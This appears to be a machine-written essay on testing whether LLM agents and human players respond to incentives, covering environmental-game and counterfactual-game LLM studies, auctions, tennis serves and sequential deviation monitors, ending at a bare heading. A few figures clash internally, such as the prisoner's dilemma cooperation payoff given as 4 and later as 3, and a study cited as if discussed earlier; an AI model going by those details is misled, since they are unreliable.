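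Adding 10 to the CLEAN payoffs is a poor test because the best action then depends on what the industrialist expects the others to do, so either choice is defensible. Adding 20 makes CLEAN better in both extreme cases. If the other combinations of choices fall between those two, CLEAN is dominant, and the industrialist's beliefs about the others can't explain why it keeps polluting.

The tester should write down the predicted direction of change before running the games. With four agents and several conditions, some result will probably change, and it will be easy to explain afterwards. The right prediction can also be surprising, because in some games where agents should randomise, equilibrium predicts that an agent won't respond to a change in its own payoff.

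Changes to the description need a control too. If rewording the prompt without altering its meaning shifts behaviour by 10 percentage points, a 12-point shift after assigning a new role is very weak evidence that the role itself had an effect. Some descriptions also reasonably change what the agent is trying to achieve. Someone who asks a model to play an environmental activist probably wants it to campaign, even if staying at home has a higher payoff in the table.

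### Roles and payoff tables in an environmental game

Manoranjan and Gaikwad studied how roles and payoff tables affect LLM agents. The four players in their games are an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen, and one model plays all four in separate prompts. Each player chooses between a green action (produce cleanly, regulate, campaign, or buy green products) and an alternative, so there are 16 possible action profiles.

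The researchers wrote 53 scenarios. In the 41 they call green-dominant, it is a Nash equilibrium for all four players to act green. In one of these, a carbon tax makes clean production four times as profitable as polluting. In the other 12, which they call tragedy-dominant, it is an equilibrium for all four to choose the alternative. In one of these, a trade embargo cuts off the parts that clean production needs.

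They tested four small open models: Qwen-32B, Qwen-7B, Llama-8B and Mistral-7B. Agents either received a description of their role or did not, and either saw a table of payoffs for all 16 profiles or had to infer the payoffs from the story. The researchers ran every scenario five times in each of these four conditions, which gave 205 green-dominant and 60 tragedy-dominant runs per model and condition. These are the percentages of runs that ended at an equilibrium:

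| Scenarios and model | Role, payoffs hidden | Role, payoffs shown | No role, payoffs hidden | No role, payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green-dominant: Qwen-32B | 89.3 | 74.6 | 96.1 | 16.6 |
| Green-dominant: Qwen-7B | 95.6 | 97.6 | 95.6 | 52.7 |
| Green-dominant: Llama-8B | 100 | 99.5 | 97.6 | 93.2 |
| Green-dominant: Mistral-7B | 100 | 90.2 | 98.0 | 50.2 |
| Tragedy-dominant: Qwen-32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90.0 |
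| Tragedy-dominant: Qwen-7B | 6.7 | 0 | 6.7 | 65.0 |
| Tragedy-dominant: Llama-8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tragedy-dominant: Mistral-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that roles suppress behaviour that fits the payoffs. When agents had roles, they almost never reached the equilibrium in tragedy-dominant scenarios, even when they were shown the full payoff table. Only the Qwen models reached it regularly, and only when they had no roles and were shown the payoffs.

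Qwen-32B's rise from 0 to 90 percent is the most striking result, but the same change in the prompt cut its rate in green-dominant scenarios from 96.1 to 16.6 percent. The researchers attribute this fall to removing the roles and showing the payoffs together, but by their own counts the agents had no role in either condition. If Qwen-32B had begun to follow the payoffs, the table should have helped it in both kinds of scenario. An agent that always acts green would score 100 percent in green-dominant scenarios and zero in the others, and one that never acts green would score the reverse. Qwen-32B's scores were close to the first pattern before the change and moved most of the way to the second.

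It responded to the payoffs at least somewhat. With no roles and the payoffs shown, its agents must have acted green at least 7 percentage points more often in green-dominant scenarios than in tragedy-dominant ones, even if all four erred together in every failed run. If they erred independently, the difference was about 61 points. For Qwen-7B, the same calculations give at least 18 points and about 75. On these figures, the smaller model may have responded more to the payoffs, although its best score was much worse.

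Attainment also does not show how the models that scored zero responded to the payoffs. When Llama-8B's agents had roles and could see the payoffs, all four acted green in 204 of 205 green-dominant runs and in none of the 60 tragedy-dominant runs. They never reached the polluting equilibrium either, so one to three of the four must have chosen the alternative action in each of those 60 runs. The alternative therefore made up 25 to 75 percent of their choices, compared with less than 1 percent in green-dominant runs. Manoranjan and Gaikwad describe Llama's behaviour as "near-invariant", but only its attainment rate stayed the same.

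Showing the payoffs seems to have contributed to this. With roles and hidden payoffs, all four Llama agents acted green in 27 of the 60 tragedy-dominant runs. Mistral's count fell from 35 to zero when the payoffs were shown. So these models still responded to incentives when they had roles, though the roles may have kept some of the four agents from switching.

### What else differed between the conditions

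Manoranjan and Gaikwad explain in their appendix that agents without a role also received different instructions. The prompt described them as players in a strategic game, instructed them to choose a best response to the others' expected actions, and mentioned Nash equilibrium by name. When the payoffs were visible, the prompt instructed them to identify a Nash equilibrium directly.

Qwen-32B's 90 percent may therefore show that it can find an equilibrium when given the table and asked for one, which is different from pursuing a higher payoff without being asked. To separate the two, a tester would have to show the table without mentioning equilibrium.

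The models' written explanations don't establish whether they respond to incentives. The researchers searched the explanations for words such as "Nash", "payoff" and "best response", and found game-theoretic terms in 99.7 percent of Qwen-32B's explanations when it had no role and could see the payoffs, but those words were already in its instructions. Llama and Mistral also used such terms often, yet never reached the polluting equilibrium.

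Some descriptions also contradicted the payoffs. In the standard text, CLEAN means that the industrialist accepts lower short-term margins, and the citizen's green action is to "pay more for green products". But in the carbon tax scenario, clean production is more profitable and green products are 30 percent cheaper. A model that relies on the text will make mistakes in the scenarios where acting green has the higher payoff.

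The researchers never changed the payoffs while keeping the story fixed, which is the most important limit. Green-dominant and tragedy-dominant scenarios differ in both, so Llama's agents might have responded to the payoffs or to a story about an economic emergency. Hiding or showing the table doesn't resolve this, because it changes what the agents know about their incentives but not the incentives themselves.

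The 60 tragedy-dominant runs are also weaker evidence than they seem. They consist of 12 stories run five times each, at a setting that makes a model's answers vary little, so the repetitions mostly show that a model answers the same story consistently. Only the variety among the 12 stories provides evidence about whether the result extends to others.

Manoranjan and Gaikwad report that 88.6 percent of the equilibria Qwen-32B reached without roles and with visible payoffs were polluting, which is hard to reconcile with their counts. Only 54 of the 88 equilibria in that condition, or 61 percent, were in tragedy-dominant scenarios. The higher figure could be right if 24 of the 34 equilibria in green-dominant scenarios were also polluting. That would require those games to have a polluting equilibrium as well as a green one, and Qwen-32B would then have reached the green one in only 10 of 205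 runs. However, a separate breakdown lists no polluting outcomes in the 60 runs where Qwen-32B reached 54 equilibria. The figures for Qwen-7B in the same condition are also inconsistent, since 132 of its 147 equilibria are reported as green but only 108 were in green-dominant scenarios.

The researchers describe the polluting equilibrium as individually beneficial but collectively harmful. The game's payoffs fit that description only if the four players' total is lower when everyone pollutes than when everyone acts green. In the debt-crisis example, the researchers print only the industrialist's payoffs, so a reader can't check the total. The environmental story makes "collectively harmful" plausible, but an agent that pollutes might be choosing the outcome with the highest total payoff in the game.

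### Familiar games with unfamiliar payoffs

All four of these models are small and came out by the end of 2024. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) tests larger and somewhat newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large. It examines whether models work out what to do from the payoffs or repeat strategies memorised in training. To test this, it changes the payoffs, the names of the actions, or both in the prisoner's dilemma and rock-paper-scissors, two games that appear in every model's training data.

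The prisoner's dilemma lasted 16 rounds. Each player earned 4 points a round if both cooperated and 2 if both defected, and a lone defector earned 6 while the cooperator earned 1. Against a program that always defected, a model could earn at most 32 points, by defecting every round. Most models scored around 30, so they cooperated in about two rounds and lost a point each time. Mistral Large did much worse. With one style of prompt it averaged 18.6 points, roughly what a player would earn by cooperating in 13 of the 16 rounds.

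The researchers then kept the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma but renamed the actions after those in another game, the stag hunt. Stronger models played much as before, while Mistral Large became more erratic. This suggests the stronger models weren't relying on the words "cooperate" and "defect".

The models had more difficulty when the payoffs changed. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Hunting the stag corresponds to cooperating, and no outcome pays more than doing so together. But if one hunter goes after a hare, the other's best response is to do the same, so the game has two equilibria. A model that follows the payoffs should therefore cooperate more than in the prisoner's dilemma if it expects its partner to cooperate. Georgousis and colleagues found that many models moved towards cooperation, often after a delay, but Claude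 Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 remained more cautious.

These results are hard to interpret for two reasons. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 and Llama 3.3 already cooperated in all 16 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves, so we can't tell from their cooperation in the stag hunt whether they respond to incentives. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 could have cooperated more, but a player who expects its partner to hunt hares should hunt hares too, so their caution could come from pessimism about the partner rather than a failure to read the payoffs. Pairing them with a program that always hunts the stag would rule out that explanation.

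Rock-paper-scissors gives a sharper prediction. In the ordinary game, the only equilibrium is to play each action a third of the time. The researchers tripled the stakes when rock meets paper, so that paper gains 3 and rock loses 3, and left the other payoffs at 1. Suppose the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*. The average payoffs are

rock: s − 3p

paper: 3r − s

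scissors: p − r

In equilibrium all three expected payoffs must be zero, which gives r = p = 1/5 and s = 3/5. Scissors should appear in 60 percent of rounds, although the tripled stakes apply only when paper meets rock. The larger prize makes paper tempting and rock risky, and scissors beats paper without risking a tripled loss. A model that gives the memorised answer of one third each will get this wrong, and so will one that favours the action with the biggest prize.

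Many models continued to play each action about one third of the time. Georgousis and colleagues point to their near-zero total scores, but these are weak evidence because two players average zero whether they both mix evenly or both play the new equilibrium. The deviation gain distinguishes these cases. Against an even mixture, always playing paper earns (3 − 1)/3, or 0.67 points a round, for a total of 16 over the 24 rounds of a game. At the equilibrium, the gain is zero. It is therefore better to report how often each action was played, and the models' near-uniform play suggests that many were using a remembered answer.

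The researchers also reversed the rules, so that scissors beats rock and rock beats paper. With ordinary stakes, the equilibrium is still to play each action a third of the time, so a model that ignored the new rules could do just as well against an unpredictable opponent. The change can show that a model has ignored the rules only when the opponent has a pattern to exploit, such as a program that cycles through the actions. The stronger Claude models coped fairly well with the new rules, while Mistral Large adapted more slowly and less consistently.

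*LLMs as Machini Moralis* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) also found differences between types of model. GPT-4o cooperated too much in standard economic games and responded little to incentives, while the reasoning model o3-mini, which works through a problem at length before it answers, came closer to maximising its payoff. But reasoning at length didn't reliably help in the repeated games of Georgousis and colleagues, where DeepSeek R1, also a reasoning model, often scored fewer points than models that simply cooperated. A model that defects against a copy of itself may be applying reasoning that is correct for a single round to a game of sixteen rounds, where it works badly.

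Lu and colleagues also propose fine-tuning a model, or training it further, to give it a stated preference, such as caring only about its own payoff. A tester would then not have to guess which payoffs the model cares about. The models named in both papers date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so the results are a poor guide to how the newest models respond to incentives. Testers can rerun the altered games on any model, though the published versions may end up in training data. They can avoid this problem by drawing new payoffs for every run.

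### An extra dollar for one bidder

Behaviour may change in the right direction but by much less than equilibrium predicts. *Second-Price Auctions with Asymmetric Payoffs* (Avery and Kagel, 1997) studied people in an auction where, in theory, a tiny change in payoffs has an enormous effect.

Two bidders compete for an object whose value to both is the sum of two random numbers between $1 and $4. Each bidder sees only one of the numbers. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. In the symmetric equilibrium, each bids twice the number they see. If one sees $3 and the other $2, the bids are $6 and $4, and the winner pays $4 for an object worth $5. The loser would have had to pay $6 to win it. Neither would want to change their bid even after learning both numbers, so a dislike of risk doesn't alter this equilibrium.

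Now suppose that one bidder receives an extra dollar if she wins, and both bidders know this. One might expect her to bid about a dollar more. In equilibrium, however, she has to win every time. To see why, suppose that each bidder sometimes wins. If their bids rise smoothly with their numbers, there must be some pair of numbers at which the bids tie. At that point the object is worth exactly a dollar more to her than to him. If the tied bid is below her value, she would rather win and should bid more. If it isn't, it must be above his value, and he should bid less. One of them always has a reason to move, so a tie can't occur in equilibrium. (There are also equilibria in which he always wins, but theorists set these aside because they rely on dominated bids.)

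The same argument applies to an advantage of one cent. That cent should reduce the seller's expected revenue from $4.00 to at most $3.51, because the other bidder can no longer hope to win at a good price and so bids low. Avery and Kagel call this effect explosive.

They chose an advantage of one dollar because they doubted that people would react to much less. This made the auction price useless as a test, since the equilibrium price could then be anywhere from $3.50 to $4.50, on either side of the original $4.00. The theory still made sharp predictions about other things:

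- disadvantaged bidders should bid less than people in the ordinary auction, especially when they see a high number;
- for the same number, advantaged bidders should bid at least $3 more than disadvantaged ones;
- advantaged bidders should win all or nearly all of the auctions.

Disadvantaged bidders lowered their bids, but far too little. The gap between the two types was only slightly more than $1. Disadvantaged bidders lost money on average, and they could have broken even by bidding too low to win. Their average deviation gain was therefore at least as large as their average loss. Avery and Kagel attribute most of this to the winner's curse. A bidder tends to win when the other bidder has seen a low number, and people who forget this pay too much.

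The advantaged bidders bid close to a best response to their rivals' actual bids. They fell short of equilibrium because in equilibrium their rivals would have bid much less. Participants took turns in the two positions, and the same people did well with the extra dollar and badly without it, so the difference isn't a matter of some people being better at auctions.

Experienced bidders came closer to equilibrium, though the improvement was small and uneven. Avery and Kagel note that in earlier experiments, too, equilibrium seldom predicted the exact bids but often predicted the direction in which they would change. Their own experiment only loosely supports the claim about direction. The theory predicted a gap of at least $3, and the observed gap was about $1. That is the right direction, but the simpler assumption that people bid more for things they value more predicts it too.

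### Firms with more at stake

Outside the laboratory, researchers cannot assign firms new payoffs, but they can compare firms that have more to gain from a good decision with firms that have less. Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, compared electricity companies in Texas, which opened a daily spot market in August 2001. Companies sold most of their power through private contracts and used the spot market to balance supply and demand. For each hour, every firm submitted a schedule of how much it would supply at each price. The researchers had detailed data on each firm's bids and marginal costs (the cost of generating a little more), so they could compare its schedule with the one that would have maximised its profit.

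Firms with large stakes in the market came close to this benchmark. Smaller firms submitted schedules that were much too steep, so the price had to rise a long way before they offered more power. For example, a firm that could generate extra power for $20 a unit but offered it only at $60 would miss a profitable sale whenever the price settled at $40.

The comparison fits the idea that firms respond to incentives when the incentives are large enough to justify the expense. Suppose good bidding raises profits by 10 percent but requires a team of traders who cost $1 million a year. A firm that earns $50 million from the market would gain $5 million by hiring them. A firm that earns $500,000 would gain only $50,000, so it should leave its bids as they are, even though its deviation gain is a tenth of its earnings. Higher stakes may have had so little effect in Cox, Smith and Walker's auctions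 because laboratory participants can't hire traders.

But large and small firms also differ in other ways, and the researchers didn't choose which firms had large stakes. In the working paper *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Restructured Electricity Markets*, Hortaçsu and Puller found that the cost of adjusting output, limits on transmission lines and collusion couldn't account for the steep schedules. The smaller firms also moved closer to the benchmark over time, as one would expect if they were learning.

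A firm's stakes are harder to separate from its ability. *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency* (Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues, 2019) returns to the Texas market and explains the differences between firms by how many steps of strategic reasoning each appeared to take. Large stakes might lead a firm to invest in better traders, who reason further. Or firms with able managers might both grow large and bid well, in which case raising a small firm's stakes would not improve its bids. Comparing firms at one moment can't distinguish these explanations. A better test would be to check whether a firm's bids moved towards the benchmark after it bought more power plants but kept the same traders.

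## Testing agents that should randomise

An incentive test usually predicts that an agent will choose an action more often when the action pays more. In games where agents should randomise, however, changing one agent's payoff changes the opponent's equilibrium behaviour but not the agent's own. An agent that played the Nash equilibrium perfectly would therefore show no response to a change in its own payoff.

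### How one player's payoffs determine the other's mix

Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, ran a version of matching pennies with these payoffs, in cents, with Row's first:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | 80, 40 | 40, 80 |
| **Row plays Bottom** | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

In every cell one player gets 40 and could get 80 by switching, so no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. Both players have to randomise. But a player will keep using two actions only if they earn the same on average, since otherwise it would do better to drop the worse one. If Row plays Top with probability *p*, Column's average payoffs are

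Left: 40p + 80(1 − p), or 80 − 40p

Right: 80p + 40(1 − p), or 40 + 40p

Column's two expected payoffs are equal only when *p* is one half. Row's payoffs don't appear in this calculation because each player's equilibrium mix is the one that makes the other player indifferent.

For this reason, an agent's deviation gain is a poor measure of its mix. If Column plays Left half the time, Row earns 60 on average whether it always plays Top, never does, or tosses a coin, so Row's deviation gain is zero in all three cases. But if Row always plays Top, Column could earn 80 by always playing Right instead of 60 by mixing evenly. To judge an agent's mix, the tester therefore has to calculate what the opponent could gain by deviating.

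### A bigger prize that should change nothing

Goeree and Holt then raised Row's payoff for Top and Left from 80 to 320. Column's payoffs stayed the same, so Row should still play Top half the time, but Column's mix has to change. If Column plays Left with probability *q*, Row earns 40 + 280*q* from Top and 80 − 40*q* from Bottom, which are equal when *q* is one eighth. In another version, they lowered the same payoff from 80 to 44, which raises the equilibrium value of *q* to ten elevenths.

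The participants were economics undergraduates, with 25 in each role, and they played each version once.

| Row's payoff for Top and Left | Top: equilibrium | Top: observed | Left: equilibrium | Left: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 90.9% | 80% |

The Column players were fairly close to equilibrium in all three versions, but the Row players were close only in the first. With the 320-cent prize, Top earned an average of 84.8 cents against the actual Column players, and Bottom earned 73.6. The 24 of 25 Row players who chose Top were therefore choosing a best response, even though the group was 46 percentage points away from its equilibrium mix. The average deviation gain across all 25 was less than half a cent.

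That result is fragile, because 16 percent of 25 people is four people. If one of the four had chosen Right, the share playing Left would have fallen to 12 percent, and Bottom would have earned 1.6 cents more than Top. The Row players couldn't have known which choice would earn more. A safer conclusion is that neither choice would have cost them much, which is always true when the opponent is near its equilibrium mix.

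The four Column players who chose Left made a much more expensive mistake. Nearly every Row player chose Top, so Left earned 41.6 cents on average and Right 78.4. If all the Column players had chosen Right, Top would have earned only 40 cents and Bottom 80. The Row players' eagerness for the large prize left them open to exploitation, but the Column players didn't fully exploit it.

Risk aversion can't explain why Row departs from the equilibrium prediction. Column's payoff is always either 40 or 80, so Column is indifferent only when Row plays Top half the time, whatever Column's attitude to risk. Risk aversion does affect which choice is Row's best response. If a Row player's utility is the square root of the money, Top is the better choice only when Column plays Left more than about 18 percent of the time, so Bottom is better against the observed 16 percent.

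Researchers call Row's shift towards the action with the larger prize an own-payoff effect. Compared with the first version, the 320-cent prize raised Row's use of Top by 48 percentage points, where equilibrium predicts no change. It also lowered Column's use of Left by 32 points, close to the 37.5-point fall that equilibrium predicts, even though Column's payoffs were unchanged. Row responded to its own incentives and Column responded to Row's, but Row's response would count as a failure in a test of Row's mix alone.

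The effect persists as players gain experience. Goeree and Holt cite experiments by Jack Ochs on a similar game, in which players in Row's position still chose Top well over half the time after as many as 50 rounds. In ten-round versions of Goeree and Holt's own games, the effect was smaller but in the same direction. Quantal response equilibrium allows for this effect.

In the first version, 48 percent of the Row players chose Top, almost exactly the predicted half. Goeree and Holt argue that the equilibrium prediction is right there "only by coincidence", because the payoffs are symmetric and people have no reason to favour either action. People who ignore the payoffs altogether will also split about evenly between two actions, so a tester should use a game whose equilibrium mix is uneven.

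### Equal payoffs and no pattern

When agents play the same game many times, the tester can check two conditions: every action an agent uses should earn the same on average, and the agent's choices should follow no pattern an opponent could predict. Both are necessary. Someone who alternates strictly between heads and tails plays each half the time, and the two may earn the same against an opponent who hasn't noticed the pattern, but one who has will win every round.

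If the tester knows the payoffs, the simplest check is to compare the frequency of each action with its equilibrium probability. This takes a lot of data. If a player should choose heads half the time but chooses it 60 percent of the time, a standard test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate needs about 190 rounds to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

If the payoffs are unknown, the tester can still compare what each action earned. In games that end in a win or a loss, this means comparing win rates. Pearson's chi-square test measures how much the number of wins from each action differs from the number expected if both actions had the same chance of winning.

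To look for patterns, the tester can count runs, which are unbroken strings of the same choice. The sequence left, left, right, left has three runs. If an agent made *m* choices of one kind and *n* of the other in random order, the expected number of runs is

1 + 2mn/(m + n).

Many more runs than this mean that the agent switches too often, and many fewer mean that it repeats itself too much.

### Card players and tennis players

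Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, applied both tests to students in a card experiment and to professional tennis players.

The card data came from an experiment that Barry O'Neill published in 1987. Twenty-five pairs of people each played a game 105 times, for a nickel a hand. Each player chose an Ace, Two, Three or Joker. In the only equilibrium, both players choose the Joker 40 percent of the time and each number card 20 percent of the time.

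The averages were close to this. By Walker and Wooders's figures, people in one role chose the Joker 36 percent of the time and people in the other role 43 percent, but individuals ranged from 16 to 72 percent. The test rejected equal win rates for 10 of the 50 players at the 5 percent level, where chance alone would produce two or three. James Brown and Robert Rosenthal had already found similar rejection rates in 1990, when they re-examined O'Neill's data and tested each player's mix directly.

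In one pair, a player mixed badly, choosing the Joker 72 percent of the time. The opponent failed to take advantage, playing the Joker only a third of the time despite winning 83 percent of hands with it, compared with 21 percent with a number card.

The runs test rejected random ordering for 15 of the 50 players, 13 of whom switched too often between the Joker and the number cards. Psychologists have long found that people switch too often when they try to be random.

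Perhaps an hour or two in a laboratory is too short to learn to be unpredictable. Professional tennis players have had years of practice, with a lot of money at stake. The server aims at the receiver's left or right, and the receiver guesses which side to favour. Walker and Wooders illustrate this with hypothetical chances that the server wins the point:

| | Receiver favours left | Receiver favours right |
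|---|---|---|
| **Serve to the left** | 58% | 79% |
| **Serve to the right** | 73% | 49% |

If the receiver favours left two-thirds of the time, the server wins 65 percent of points with either serve. At any other mix, one direction wins more often. Comparing a server's win rates in the two directions therefore tests the receiver's mix rather than the server's.

In a real match nobody can observe the receiver's guess or the numbers in the table, so the researchers could use only where each serve went and who won the point. They recorded 3,026 first serves from videotapes of ten men's matches, mostly finals of major tournaments. Because the players' chances of winning a point depend on who is serving and from which side of the court, the researchers treated each match as four separate games, 40 in all.

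Servers won 64 percent of points when they served to the left and 65 percent when they served to the right. The test rejected equal win rates in only one of the 40 games, when chance alone would produce two rejections. But the runs test found strong evidence across the 40 games that the order of serves was not random. In a 1987 match, for example, Stefan Edberg hit 47 serves to the left and 22 to the right from one side of the court. Random ordering would produce about 31 runs of serves in the same direction, and he had 40.

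### How large a mistake could the tests miss?

The tennis players passed the test of equal win rates, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the test can miss large differences. When Jimmy Connors served to John McEnroe from one side of the court at Wimbledon in 1982, he won 50 percent of points on serves to the left and 70 percent on serves to the right. With only 78 serves, that difference of 20 percentage points wasn't significant at the 5 percent level.

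Pooling the 40 games makes deviations from equilibrium easier to detect. Walker and Wooders calculated that if every receiver in their example favoured left half the time instead of two-thirds, the pooled test would detect it 58 percent of the time. Against such receivers, a server could win 68.5 percent of points by always serving to the left, compared with 65 percent in equilibrium. So even with 3,000 serves, the test had a 42 percent chance of missing a deviation that would let servers win 3.5 percentage points more.

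Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, used 465,262 serves from more than 3,000 matches, recorded by the ball-tracking system Hawk-Eye. They needed a new test because one earlier test relies on an approximation whose small errors accumulate over thousands of games. In simulations of 7,000 games, that earlier test rejected equilibrium every time, even when the simulated players followed it exactly. In the same simulations, the new test had an 85 percent chance of detecting a deviation in which every receiver favoured left 65 percent of the time instead of two-thirds. The server's gain from deviating in response would be about a third of a percentage point.

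Even with this much data, the researchers couldn't reject equal win rates for men. The result for women's first serves was ambiguous. Because the new test includes a random draw, the researchers ran it 10,000 times on the same data, and it rejected equal win rates at the 5 percent level in 45 percent of runs. The departures came from matches with lower-ranked receivers. When the receiver was ranked above the median, the women's results were also consistent with equilibrium. Gauriot and colleagues suggest that men who guess badly when receiving don't stay at this level for long, because serves in men's tennis are faster and decide more points.

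Both men and women still switched direction too often. The estimates imply that a man who serves left and right equally often overall will follow a serve to the right with another to the right 42 percent of the time, and a woman 34 percent. Higher-ranked men switched less predictably than lower-ranked men, but ranking made no difference among women.

Switching may not always be a mistake, though. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) points out that a player may hit a serve better if the previous one went to the same place, or return it better if the previous one came there. The payoffs then change from serve to serve, and an equilibrium server should take the previous serves into account. The runs test assumes the game is the same on every serve.

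Anderson and colleagues allowed for these effects, added serves aimed at the receiver's body, and compared the chance of winning the service game rather than a single point. They rejected the hypothesis that this chance was equal across serve directions for most of the elite players they studied, including Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Hawk-Eye results, because a server could do better on the left after some serves and on the right after others, and the differences would cancel in the averages.

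They estimate that the best serving strategy would raise Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71 to 91.5 percent. Small advantages compound in tennis, where a server who wins 55 percent of points wins 62 percent of games, but the estimated gain is still surprisingly large. It assumes that Djokovic wouldn't adapt. It also comes from choosing the serve that looks best in each of hundreds of situations, based on estimated chances of success, which tends to inflate the gain from deviating. The researchers repeated the calculation with randomly drawn alternatives to their estimates and still found significant improvements. This makes it more likely that the players could have won more often by serving differently, but how much more often is much less certain.

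### Penalty kicks and the problem of pooling

Football penalties are a simpler contest, in which a kicker and a goalkeeper choose sides at about the same time. In a 2003 study, Ignacio Palacios-Huerta examined 1,417 kicks taken over five years and tested 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers who had each taken part in at least 30 kicks. According to Gauriot and colleagues, he rejected equal scoring rates at the 5 percent level for only two of the kickers, compared with about one expected by chance.

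Gauriot and colleagues object that a kicker usually faces a different goalkeeper each time, so his record mixes several games. Pooling them can make his choices appear to fail the equal-payoff condition even when they satisfy it in each game. Suppose a kicker scores 90 percent of the time against a weak goalkeeper and 60 percent against a strong one, whichever side he chooses. If he faces each equally often, and kicks left three-quarters of the time against the weak one and a quarter of the time against the strong one, he will score on 82.5 percent of kicks to the left and 67.5 percent to the right. Pooling can also hide real differences between the sides, and 30 kicks are too few to detect any but very large ones.

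It is also unclear whether skill at mixing carries over to other games. Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in 2008 that professional footballers played close to equilibrium in abstract laboratory games. Other researchers couldn't replicate this result, and Wooders later argued that the original data didn't support it.

### Raising the stakes or adding actions

If people mix badly because the stakes are too low, they should mix better when paid more. *Learning and Decision Costs in Experimental Constant Sum Games* (Mookherjee and Sopher, 1997) tested this with master's students in Delhi. The winner of each round received 5 rupees in some games and 10 in others. Doubling the prize doesn't change the equilibrium mix, but it doubles the cost of any mistake. Participants earned about 150 rupees on average, a substantial sum when a month's room and board in a student dormitory cost about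 600.

The researchers also varied the number of actions. In a game with four actions, the equilibrium is to play the first three 37.5, 25 and 37.5 percent of the time and never use the fourth. A game with six actions replaces the third action with three equivalent ones, each played 12.5 percent of the time in equilibrium. Ten pairs played each combination of game and prize for 40 rounds.

The students departed substantially from equilibrium in every version. Doubling the prize did not materially change how far they departed, but changing the number of actions did. Mookherjee and Sopher take this as evidence against the idea that people think harder when more money is at stake. The evidence is modest because each version had only 20 players and the prize only doubled.

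This result is compatible with the strong own-payoff effect in Goeree and Holt's experiment. Raising one payoff from 80 to 320 makes Top more attractive relative to Bottom. Doubling every prize does not change how the actions compare, so a person can respond strongly to the first change and ignore the second.

Mookherjee and Sopher also found that players mostly favoured actions that had earned more in the past. Learning from past earnings is a response to incentives, but it makes a player's next choice depend on previous results. A player can therefore fail a test for patterns because it responds to incentives.

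### Detecting a departure while play continues

All these tests use a fixed set of data. Someone monitoring software agents wants to catch problems as soon as possible, but rerunning an ordinary test after every round produces too many false alarms. Even if each test has a false-alarm rate of only 5 percent, an agent that randomises correctly will eventually fail one if the tester keeps checking.

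*Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) avoids this by treating the test as a series of bets against the claim that agents are behaving as they should. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money. If the claim is true, the bets aren't expected to make a profit, so the money is unlikely to ever grow very large. For a single agent that is behaving as it should, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5 percent, however long the monitor watches.

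When the monitor knows the mix that the agent is supposed to play, it multiplies its money after each round by

probability of the chosen action under the suspected mix ÷ probability under the stated mix.

Suppose an agent should play heads half the time, and the monitor suspects that it plays heads 60 percent of the time. The monitor bets on heads, so that each head multiplies its money by 1.2 and each tail by 0.8. If the suspicion is right, the money grows by about 2 percent a round and reaches 20 units after 150 to 160 rounds on average. If the agent plays heads only 55 percent of the time, and the monitor bets on that rate, detection takes about four times as long. Halving the departure also roughly quadrupled the detection time in simulated football and predator-prey games. The monitor doesn't need to guess the exact size of the departure, because it can spread its bets over several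 possibilities.

This method can also detect patterns in an agent's choices. The stated and suspected probabilities may depend on the current situation, so a monitor could treat the agent's previous choice as part of that situation and bet that the agent will switch. If a tennis player should serve in each of two directions with equal probability but switches direction 66 percent of the time, the monitor's money would reach 20 units after about 60 serves.

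A second version of the method requires the monitor to know the payoffs but not the equilibrium mix. After each round, the monitor compares what each agent earned with what every other action would have earned, and bets that some alternative is better on average. If one agent plays heads too often against an evenly mixing opponent, this version detects that the opponent could have earned more by exploiting the pattern. It assumes that the agents' joint choices are drawn independently each round from a fixed distribution, so it isn't designed for agents that are still learning.

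The version with a known mix suits the altered rock-paper-scissors game of Georgousis and colleagues, in which many language models kept mixing the three moves evenly instead of playing scissors 60 percent of the time. They made the opposite mistake to Goeree and Holt's Row players, who reacted too strongly to a change in their payoffs. A monitor that bet on an even mix would flag a model that plays this way after 21 to 25 rounds on average, about the length of one 24-round game in the rock-paper-scissors experiment.

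With LLM agents, the tester also has to decide what counts as randomising. If the model is set to always give its most likely answer, it will choose the same action whenever it sees the same prompt, so it can't mix its actions across fresh conversations. At other settings, its choices in fresh conversations are automatically independent because it can't see what it chose before, so the lack of a pattern isn't evidence that the model can be unpredictable. To test that, the tester has to let it play many rounds in one conversation, where it can see its earlier choices and may start to alternate as people do.

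## Forcing a deviation in repeated play

Players who can see earlier rounds can base their choices on what the other player did. In the prisoner's dilemma, this can make cooperation a best response, because a player who defects now may lose the other's cooperation later. It also makes the equilibrium test harder. The payoff table is enough to calculate the gain from switching in a single round, but in a repeated game the gain also depends on how the other player would have reacted, which a record without deviations doesn't show.

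Suppose two players cooperate for 100 rounds. With the payoffs used earlier, each earns 3 points a round, or 300 in all. They would produce this same record whether each planned to cooperate whatever the other did or to answer a defection by defecting for the rest of the game. In the first case, either player could have earned 500 by always defecting. In the second, a player who defected in the first round could have earned at most 104.

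### Almost any outcome can be an equilibrium

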